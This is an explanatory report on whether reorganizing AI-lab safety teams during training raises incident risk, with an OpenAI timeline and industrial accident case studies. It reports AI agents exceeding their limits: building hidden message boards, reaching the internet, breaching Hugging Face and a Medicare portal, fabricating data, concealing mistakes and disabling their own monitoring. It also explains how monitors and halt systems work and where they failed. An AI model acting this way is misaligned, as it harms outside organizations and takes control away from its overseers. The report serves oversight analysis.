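# Safety risk when AI labs reorganize oversight while training new models

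## Who oversees a model in training, and what a reorganization changes

AI labs that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, employ people to check them. Some test what a model can do, some watch it as it runs, and some can stop its training, its use inside the company or its public release. A lab's oversight consists of these people, their powers and the rules they follow. A reorganization changes who does this work, whom they report to or how they divide it. Training a large model can take months, so a reorganization may well begin and end while a model is still in training. The worry is that reorganizing makes an incident more likely, meaning a safeguard failure that causes harm or could have caused it. Hospitals, railways, chemical plants and nuclear operators faced the same worry about their own reorganizations long before AI labs existed.

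### From pretraining to release

Development begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The model takes no actions yet, so there is little behavior to watch, but evaluation teams can still test its capabilities using checkpoints, which are versions saved during the run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a published set of rules linking a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even at this stage, the rules call for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

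Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Many tasks involve running code or operating other software, so the model takes actions before the lab has finished making it safe. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, models in development "may not yet have completed safety and alignment training" (alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore puts containment first during research. The company keeps frontier training off the internet, and if its monitors detect a model getting through anyway, they alert security staff and stop the job automatically, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

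OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how an alarm reaches a person. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Once they decide to stop a job, the central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

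Internal deployment is when a lab's own staff and systems start using a model. According to 日本時事新聞, a model deployed internally at OpenAI can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which the company regards as a large change in risk. In a safety review beforehand, testers check whether the model gets around security restrictions, replay records of past coding sessions to see how it tends to behave, and assess how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Anthropic also has a review before internal deployment, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

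Before a public release, labs widen their testing again, and for the most capable models they include outside evaluators. Labs can also hold back a model at this stage. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

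### Who has the last word

The test results and the case for the safeguards go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards too weak, but it cannot block anything. Under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it would revise, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them.

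Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on marginal risk, roughly the danger its model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. In those cases, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the board, must approve the decision first, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

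Outside evaluators usually cannot stop a model, and their influence depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

Only the staff on call can stop a model within minutes. Executives and directors hold more formal power, but they act later and on information that others pass up to them. A reorganization can cut off that information even if everyone's formal powers stay the same.

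### Three kinds of change

Suppose executives at a lab called Larkfield restructure it by dissolving the central evaluation team of twelve and moving its members into product groups. The lab keeps all twelve people and their expertise, but those who test for cyberattack skills now report to the head of the coding product, whose launch they can delay.

Leadership turnover can change oversight even when the team, its tasks and its powers stay the same. Six weeks into a reinforcement learning run, Larkfield's head of safety resigns and a deputy takes over. The deputy has never stopped a run, and the researchers don't know how the deputy will treat a borderline alert.

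Or suppose the two engineers who built Larkfield's monitoring system take jobs elsewhere. New hires fill both posts within two months, so the organization chart looks the same as before. But the engineers who left knew, and never wrote down, that one alert goes off harmlessly whenever a computing cluster restarts, while a nearly identical one is always worth waking someone for. The lab has lost part of its institutional memory, the knowledge held in its people, records and routines.

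The three often come together. When a restructuring abolishes a manager's post, the manager may leave, followed by colleagues who joined to work with that manager. Resignations can also come first, leaving a team so small that executives merge it into another. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* relayed a report that several people had left OpenAI's safety teams in the summer of 2026, including the head of ethics and senior alignment staff. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team that July, which OpenAI disputes. This overlap makes evidence from any industry harder to interpret. If errors rise after two hospitals merge, the cause may be the merger itself or the loss of nurses who left because of it.

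### Transition risk and end-state risk

Transition risk is the danger that lasts only as long as the change does. While Larkfield moves its evaluators, a post is vacant, people do their old jobs alongside their new ones, and for a few weeks nobody is sure who reads the overnight alerts. These problems should fade as people settle in. The testers' dependence on the head of the coding product is an end-state risk, which will not fade because it is part of the new design.

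A reorganization's short-term and long-term effects on safety can be opposite. Suppose Larkfield had one incident a month under its old arrangement. The rate doubles during three months of reorganization, then settles at 0.8. The change causes three extra incidents and afterwards prevents one every five months, so the lab breaks even fifteen months after the transition ends. That may be a reasonable trade if all incidents are equally serious, but it is a bad one if the three months of reorganization coincide with the training of the most dangerous model the lab has ever built.

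Mistakes made during a transition can also outlast it. If a lab skips an evaluation amid the confusion and then publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back.

### Incident counts and incident rates

Comparing incident rates before and after a reorganization is a better test of whether it did harm than comparing incident counts. A lab that runs five times as many agents as before can have more incidents even if each agent is safer. The rate accounts for this by dividing incidents by exposure, such as model runs at an AI lab, patient admissions at a hospital or reactor-years in nuclear power.

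Detection is the harder problem, because a lab can only count what it notices:

recorded incidents = exposure × true incident rate × share detected

Suppose Larkfield makes a million model runs in spring and another million in autumn. In spring, 20 incidents occur and its monitors catch a fifth of them, so the lab records 4. Over the summer, it improves both its safeguards and its monitors. In autumn, 12 incidents occur and the monitors catch three quarters of them, so the lab records 9. Recorded incidents have more than doubled, although actual incidents fell by 40%. Dividing by the number of runs does not correct this, because that number did not change.

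OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its monitoring had not covered all the model use and training runs that involved tools. It then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its existing model Sol. A company that expands monitoring in this way should expect to log more incidents, even if its models behave no worse. The number published also depends on decisions about disclosure. Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements over whether to publish, 日本時事新聞 reported.

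A reorganization that damages monitoring lowers the share of misbehavior that is detected, so fewer incidents are logged just as the risk rises, and executives may mistake the drop for success. Labs can check for this by giving the monitors known cases of misbehavior and measuring how many they catch. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current internal traffic. Tests like these give a fair estimate of detection for the kinds of misbehavior that testers thought to include, and a much weaker estimate for other kinds.

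### How a reorganization could raise or lower risk

If reorganizations do affect incident rates, they would have to do so through one or more of the mechanisms below. None of these mechanisms is a finding about AI labs.

A reorganization can leave a duty with no one assigned to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems among those who may propose updates to it. If a lab abolishes a post like these, the title stays in the document but no one holds it. Others on the list can still propose updates, but each may assume that someone else will. The framework's examples of what might prompt OpenAI to reassess it include new laws, new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry, but not changes in the company's own safety staff. By contrast, Britain's Health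 and Safety Executive asks operators of hazardous plants to assess a reorganization much as they would a change of equipment, a practice that engineers call management of organizational change.

Overload slows the response to problems because alerts and evaluation requests keep arriving at the old pace while fewer trained people handle them. At OpenAI on September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors caught it within 15 minutes and a person began looking 3 minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. The report does not attribute this to a reorganization, but most of the delay came after a person was already on the case, and faster switches do little to shorten that part. The 35 seconds that Control Room needs start from the decision to stop, which depends on having someone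 awake, competent and sure of their authority.

A veto can weaken without a change to the rules. OpenAI's advisory group can only recommend, so its influence depends largely on how seriously executives take its members. A new chair takes over the old chair's powers without having the same standing with executives.

Unwritten knowledge is lost when the people who hold it leave, as with the two Larkfield engineers and their alerts. The Preparedness Framework makes a small provision for this by allowing leadership to reappoint advisory group members, who serve one-year terms, for "continuity of knowledge and experience".

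A reorganization also distracts the people who stay. Managers spend their weeks on reporting lines and budgets, and staff wonder whether they will keep their jobs. Some become reluctant to raise concerns about a training run because it feels riskier under a new boss who has not yet decided whom to keep. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected breach of its framework, but this only helps if employees are willing to do so.

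Reorganizations can also make a lab safer, and executives sometimes order them for that reason. If three teams share the monitoring of training runs, assigning the job to one of them clarifies who is responsible and removes the gaps between teams. Control Room applies the same idea technically by stopping a model at the shared infrastructure, so a halt no longer depends on whether each researcher built a stop function into their own program. Newcomers may question an alert threshold that existing staff no longer notice, and OpenAI gives "fresh and timely perspectives" as the other consideration in choosing its advisory group. Safety staff who sit with the researchers can hear about a risky experiment before it starts, while a separate department might learn of it only afterwards.

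The same move that brought that last benefit also made Larkfield's testers dependent on the coding product's chief. Whether they gain more from being close to the work than they lose in independence probably depends on details such as who sets their pay and whether they can raise a concern with someone above their new manager.

### Why training raises the stakes

When a lab reorganizes safety oversight during a training run, the model keeps changing. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Tests the old team ran on a March checkpoint may therefore be a poor guide to the model the new team inherits in May. Even a new test can underestimate the model, and OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do.

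A lab's judgment of a model's risk can change within weeks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then in development, might have critical cyber capabilities. By September 1, 25 days later, it had concluded that the model met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI attributed the firmer conclusion to more evidence and further evaluations, so the model itself need not have changed much. If a lab replaced its evaluators during such a period, the new staff would have to finish an assessment that others had begun, without some of the early doubts and hunches that were never written down.

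OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, so this work would also fall due partway through training. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A lab needs someone to write that argument and someone else with enough experience to find its flaws.

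Training offers a protection that release does not, because the model has few users, it is contained, and the lab can halt the run while it reorganizes. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Neither pause was for a reorganization, but a lab whose safety team is changing could also pause if it is willing to accept the delay.

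## Reorganizations and incidents at AI labs, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI reorganized its safety work several times between 2024 and 2026, and in 2026 its agents broke into other organizations' systems. Sorting the incidents by when they occurred, rather than when OpenAI disclosed them, changes their timing relative to departures. OpenAI disclosed many of them months later, so the news often arrived alongside news of departures, and readers could easily take one for the cause of the other.

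### OpenAI's safety teams before July 2026

In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of Superalignment, a team that researched how people might control AI systems far more capable than themselves. One, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had also led the board's attempt to fire chief executive Sam Altman the year before (Fortune, 2024). The other, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups.

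By August 2024, nearly half the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) had left, according to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about the risks "crucial". In October, Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years, partly because of constraints on what he could publish. OpenAI absorbed the AGI Readiness team into other departments. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this.

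OpenAI's Superalignment team did research, and its AGI Readiness team gave advice. Another group, safety systems, did much of the routine checking of models. Johannes Heidecke took over that group from Lilian Weng in 2024, and his work covered alignment and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. So in 2024 OpenAI lost experienced people and some of its sharpest internal critics, but probably few of the people who would have responded to a warning about a model.

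OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was even further from daily oversight. Altman announced the team in September 2024, and its job was to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it, moved its seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

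### The July reorganization

OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization affected the people who test and monitor models. WIRED reported on July 10 that Heidecke was leaving, following a reorganization meant to integrate safety with research. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. In a memo to staff, chief research officer Mark Chen attributed the change to growing demands on safety, writing that "we are training models at a much faster cadence".

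Gizmodo noted that Achiam had resigned a few days earlier. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams at the company, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

One executive was now responsible for both the research and the checks on it, which makes the checks somewhat less independent but brings them closer to the work. Glaese came from alignment work, so the arrangement is less worrying than if OpenAI had put safety under the head of a product, but the structure will remain when someone else holds the job. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

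The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI said it was streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI then told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety".

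Neither side disputes that senior staff inside existing teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree over whether those people still make up a team. This matters when risks combine, because someone has to assess whether a model's hacking skill and its skill at AI research are more dangerous together than either is alone. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain is responsible for that assessment.

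In August OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. By then, the teams overseeing alignment for the company's most powerful models were in the middle of what Axios, summarizing WIRED's reporting, called a "messy reorganization".

### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic in early October why he had quit. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", but that the stakes of this method rise as the technology becomes more capable. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, Constantin (2026) summarized his remedy as layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake can lead to disaster.

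Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, in a passage quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), but faulted a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

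On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with the outside evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

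Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but oversight depends heavily on which one the remaining staff believe. If they think the researchers lost their jobs for talking to an evaluator, they will be slower to talk to evaluators themselves, even if OpenAI had good grounds.

### When the incidents happened

The best-documented incident at OpenAI is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which began about two months before the July reorganization became public. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On May 12, an agent in training left a note for other agents in shared internal software, although OpenAI intended them to work in isolation. By May 26, an agent had reached the internet, which was also off limits. An internal team noticed both kinds of behavior in late May.

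On July 4 the agents' activity took down the shared software, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The people leading the response did not know that the agents had built themselves a message board, and did not understand what the agents' communication meant. Staff rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the messages, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

Within days the agents were communicating again. Between July 10 and 12, while looking for answers to a hard cybersecurity test, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. They then turned to OpenAI's network, where a security alert exposed them on July 19. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the agents to the attack on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

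OpenAI blames the models' training and its own safeguards. The agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI had not extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these evaluations, and it later found that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also acknowledged weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings.

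In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September and said that no personal information was believed to be involved (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). The government had learned of it only that month. Officials' emails and texts record delays and worries in Canberra as well (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

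OpenAI published further cases in batches. On September 16, it released six, along with a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They were the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). All six arose in training or evaluation. Models had fabricated data, acted without permission and tried to conceal mistakes (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

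OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, bringing the total to 19, most of them from May or June. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company rated two of the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Other cases are harder to date. OpenAI agents also ran a message board on a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Some staff had known for weeks by the time Fortune (2026) covered the story on September 7, so the activity dates from August at the latest. Oversight worked better in another case, in which staff testing a long-running model inside the company saw failures that the evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)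 described the episode on July 20, so it began before then.

| Date | Oversight at OpenAI | Incidents at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment's leaders resign and the team ends | |
| October 2024 | Brundage resigns and AGI Readiness ends | |
| By February 2026 | Mission Alignment ends | |
| May 2026 | | Agents in training start a message board and reach the internet; one team notices |
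| June 2026 | | Medicare breach |
| July 4–5, 2026 | | Agents cause an outage; security team opens an incident |
| July 10–12, 2026 | News breaks that Heidecke is leaving and safety now sits under research | Hugging Face breach |
| July 19, 2026 | | OpenAI detects the agents |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness work moves to specialists in existing teams; whether the team survives is disputed | |
| September 20, 2026 | | Agent in training sends questions to an outside chatbot |
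| October 2026 | Robinson's essay appears; OpenAI fires three researchers | |

### Did the July reorganization cause the incidents?

The reorganization cannot have caused most of OpenAI's 19 cases, because most occurred before it. At least ten were disclosed in September and October, after the reorganization, so dating the cases by disclosure could make it look like a disaster. For the reorganization to have mattered in mid-May, it would need to have been disrupting work two months before it became public.

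It is less clear whether the reorganization contributed to the breach of Hugging Face's own systems, which took place in the same week that Heidecke told staff he was leaving. By then the agents were already communicating and reaching the internet, and one team had failed to raise the alarm. But OpenAI had a second chance to catch them between July 5, when it opened a security incident, and July 10. WIRED described the departure as following the reorganization, so some of the restructuring was probably under way during those days. Managers preoccupied with it could have been slower to ask why an internal tool had collapsed.

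To test this, an investigator would need to know whether the people leading the July response were new to their posts, and whether the team that saw the warning signs in May would normally have reported them to someone who was leaving. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its detection and response. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the models' behavior independently. But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to cover only July 7 to 13. That period excludes the sighting in late May and the detection on July 19, where a problem with staffing or reporting lines would be easiest to find.

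Only events after July can reveal much about the reorganization's effects, and the evidence from them is mixed. An agent reached an outside chatbot on September 20. In October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). But about a week after the reported end of the Preparedness team, OpenAI judged that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and around the start of October it shelved a launch of Astra because the model had failed OpenAI's safety tests. OpenAI would have been less likely to do either if the reorganization had severely weakened its testing.

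### Could earlier changes have done it?

The departures of senior safety researchers in 2024 came early enough to have contributed to what went wrong in May 2026. Leike complained that safety had lost priority, which, if true, is a lasting weakness rather than a temporary disruption. It would also fit the later failures. OpenAI ran its monitors on many training runs but not on these evaluations, and a team that saw agents doing things they should not have been able to do did not get that information to the people who needed it. If more senior safety researchers had still been there, someone might have insisted on monitoring the evaluations or raised the alarm about the agents more forcefully.

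There is no direct evidence for this. OpenAI surely rebuilt much of its monitoring and testing in the intervening two years, and Heidecke ran safety systems throughout. A gap in monitoring can also open without any departures if a lab adds evaluations faster than it extends monitoring to them. The closure of Mission Alignment is an even less likely cause. It came only a few months before the first warning sign, but the team's seven members promoted the company's mission and were unlikely to be reading agents' logs.

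### Incidents that led to reorganizations

There is better evidence that incidents lead to reorganizations than the reverse. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI redirected staff to security, safety and alignment. It also began setting clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. These changes count as a reorganization because they alter who does oversight work, and OpenAI says the breach prompted them. Robinson's resignation was partly a reaction to the same failures.

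The July merger of safety and research became public nine days before OpenAI detected the agents, so the breach did not prompt the merger. The breach could have prompted the end-of-July change to Preparedness, although the reported reason was streamlining.

Something similar had happened at xAI. In May 2025, its Grok chatbot began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions that had bypassed its review process, and said it would set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The incident came shortly before this reorganization, so it would be wrong to blame the new team for it when comparing labs' incident rates.

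Chen's memo suggests a third possibility, that reorganizations and incidents have a common cause. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and Chen gave this as a reason for restructuring. Faster training also leaves less time to check each model. A lab under that pressure could reorganize more and have more incidents without either causing the other.

### Other labs

Other labs had incidents with their agents too. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9, 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to the company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. None of these companies went through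 OpenAI's July reorganization, so such incidents can happen without a reorganization, though one might still make them more frequent.

In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan would succeed Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, as the officer responsible for its safety framework. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained new powers over outside review.

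By November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu was chief of Google DeepMind, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Co-founder Demis Hassabis had long held that position. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, which human reviewers had mostly handled. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

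These changes are hard to compare with incidents, unlike those at OpenAI. A new chief executive or owner may leave the safety teams unchanged or transform them. To tell which happened, one would need to know who could test, monitor and stop a model before and after the change, and the announcements do not include that information.

### What the dates can establish

The dates show that the July reorganization did not cause most of OpenAI's published incidents, and that the Hugging Face breach did not prompt the reorganization. They are much less useful for measuring whether reorganizing raises the incident rate, partly because there are so few independent events. OpenAI's 19 cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, since most come from the same two months and some may share a cause. A rate cannot be estimated from a handful of reorganizations and one cluster of incidents.

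Disclosure is also very uneven. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which draws partly on public sources, 21 of the 24 public cases came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, and only 3 from OpenAI. These counts depend heavily on how much each company chose to publish, so they are a poor guide to which company had more problems. OpenAI's later disclosures would push the comparison the other way, for the same reason. METR had documented 44 incidents across major developers by the time The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Disclosure of events like these remains largely voluntary in the United States. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune that the transparency laws passed there so far would not have covered them.

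The cluster of incidents in May and June may partly reflect where people looked. After the breach, OpenAI searched old training and evaluation records with improved monitors, so it was more likely to find misbehavior from the spring than it had been at the time. OpenAI also paused training twice, which would have reduced the number of new incidents regardless of who was in charge of safety.

Meanwhile, the models became more capable, which alone can raise the incident rate. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the model behind the breach, agents increasingly shared data with each other without permission and probed the systems around them. A team that kept the same people, duties and managers throughout such a run would still have faced more misbehavior at the end than at the start.

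METR has asked for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyze their training data. That access would help explain why the agents acted as they did. To find out whether a reorganization played a part, the investigators would also need the duty rosters, the dates when managers changed, and the messages in which someone first said something looked wrong.

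## What accident inquiries found about earlier reorganizations

Investigators of industrial accidents have often had staffing records of the kind outsiders lack for the incidents at OpenAI. In several cases they traced a disaster to a reorganization, sometimes one that had begun years earlier. The most detailed accounts concern a gas plant, an oil refinery, a space shuttle and a military aircraft.

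### Longford, 1998

On September 25, 1998, a pump shut down at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, Australia. Part of the plant became so cold that its steel turned brittle. When operators restarted the flow of warm oil, a vessel fractured and released flammable gas. The explosion killed two workers and seriously injured eight, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*.

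Six years before the September 1998 explosion at its Longford plant, Esso moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne. Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, recounts that Esso also changed the jobs of operators and maintenance staff between 1993 and 1997, and that operators took on troubleshooting. A restructuring in 1993 cut the number of supervisors and made the shift supervisor's job largely administrative, according to Human Factors 101's *Organisational change*, written by a former inspector at Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported that Esso cut its workforce by 16% between 1992 and 1998 and halved its maintenance jobs.

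A royal commission concluded that the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to give its staff the knowledge to handle what happened that day. The reorganization had removed people who might have supplied that knowledge. An engineer on site could have noticed the danger without being asked, but operators had to realize they needed help before they would call Melbourne.

Esso's own safety rules required a risk assessment of such changes, and the company had not done one. But in its report, Dawson's *The Esso Longford gas plant accident* (1999), the commission wrote that a link between this failure and the accident was "hard to evaluate" (quoted in Human Factors 101). It said only that an assessment "may have exposed important and relevant weaknesses" in operators' knowledge, training, communication and procedures.

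Others were more certain than the commission, but they disagreed with each other. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins judged the engineers' move crucial, according to the blog post *Safety and accident analysis*. Exxon, Esso's parent company, found in its own study that neither staffing nor maintenance levels had contributed to the accident, Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* reported. Exxon had an obvious interest in that finding, though its investigators conceded that a detailed hazard study of the plant, which Esso had never carried out, would probably have identified the danger. The commission's caution seems right, because although the move took expertise away from the plant, nobody could show that an engineer would have been in the right place at the right time.

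### Texas City, 2005

BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting one of its units pumped liquid into a tower for three hours without realizing that none was leaving. Flammable liquid overflowed through a vent stack and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

Amoco had managed safety centrally, and its process safety group, which worked to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, reported to a senior vice president. BP disbanded the group and spread its work among business units and voluntary committees, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). An independent panel found that the change left "a number of weak process safety voices" with no influence over strategic decisions.

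BP then kept reorganizing the refinery itself. In 2001 it combined the site with four chemical plants and pooled their safety departments, but it dissolved the combined complex three years later. The refinery had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. Weeks before the explosion, consultants told its leaders that they had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes" in so short a time. BP's policy was to manage organizational changes for safety, but the refinery's managers mostly just discussed them instead of giving them the formal review used for equipment changes.

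Control-room staffing is the most direct link between reorganization and the explosion. In 1999 BP cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly 25% and merged two control-room jobs into one. This time managers did carry out a formal assessment, which recommended a second operator for critical stages of startup and shutdown. In 2001 BP gave the single operator a third unit to run, and a new assessment called for two operators at any planned startup. Managers did not apply this recommendation to the section that later exploded.

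On the day of the accident, one operator was running all three units. BP estimated that this took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when the units were running steadily, and he was starting one of them up. It was his 29th consecutive day of work. His supervisor left for a family emergency, and nobody who knew the unit took over.

BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety, and its own accident report did not list funding decisions among the root causes, as EHS Today's *CSB* noted. The refinery had also been dangerous long before the merger. It had 39 deaths in 32 years, according to *Examining Organizational and Safety Culture Causes of the BP Texas City Refinery*, and in a 1996 Amoco staffing review, workers already feared that a minimum crew could not handle emergencies. The Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting by both owners. The merger probably made the refinery more dangerous, but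 it is unclear by how much.

### Columbia, 2003

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) attributed the disaster as much to NASA's organizational culture as to the foam.

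NASA cut the shuttle workforce, including contractors, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. In 1996 it moved control of the program from its Washington headquarters to the Johnson Space Center in Houston, undoing a reform it had made after losing the shuttle Challenger ten years earlier. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program from headquarters, argued that this was "a safety issue" and resigned when he lost the argument. NASA also handed much of the shuttle's operation, including many safety inspections, to a contractor and cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half.

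The remaining safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money because programs "bought" safety services from the people who were supposed to check them. One safety manager in Houston had to give headquarters an independent assessment of his own activities. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board's chair, Hal Gehman, described the organizational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances".

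That loss mattered once Columbia was in orbit. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers had decided before any analysis that the foam strike was a maintenance problem, and they declined to request them. Safety staff with their own budget and analysts would have been better placed to insist.

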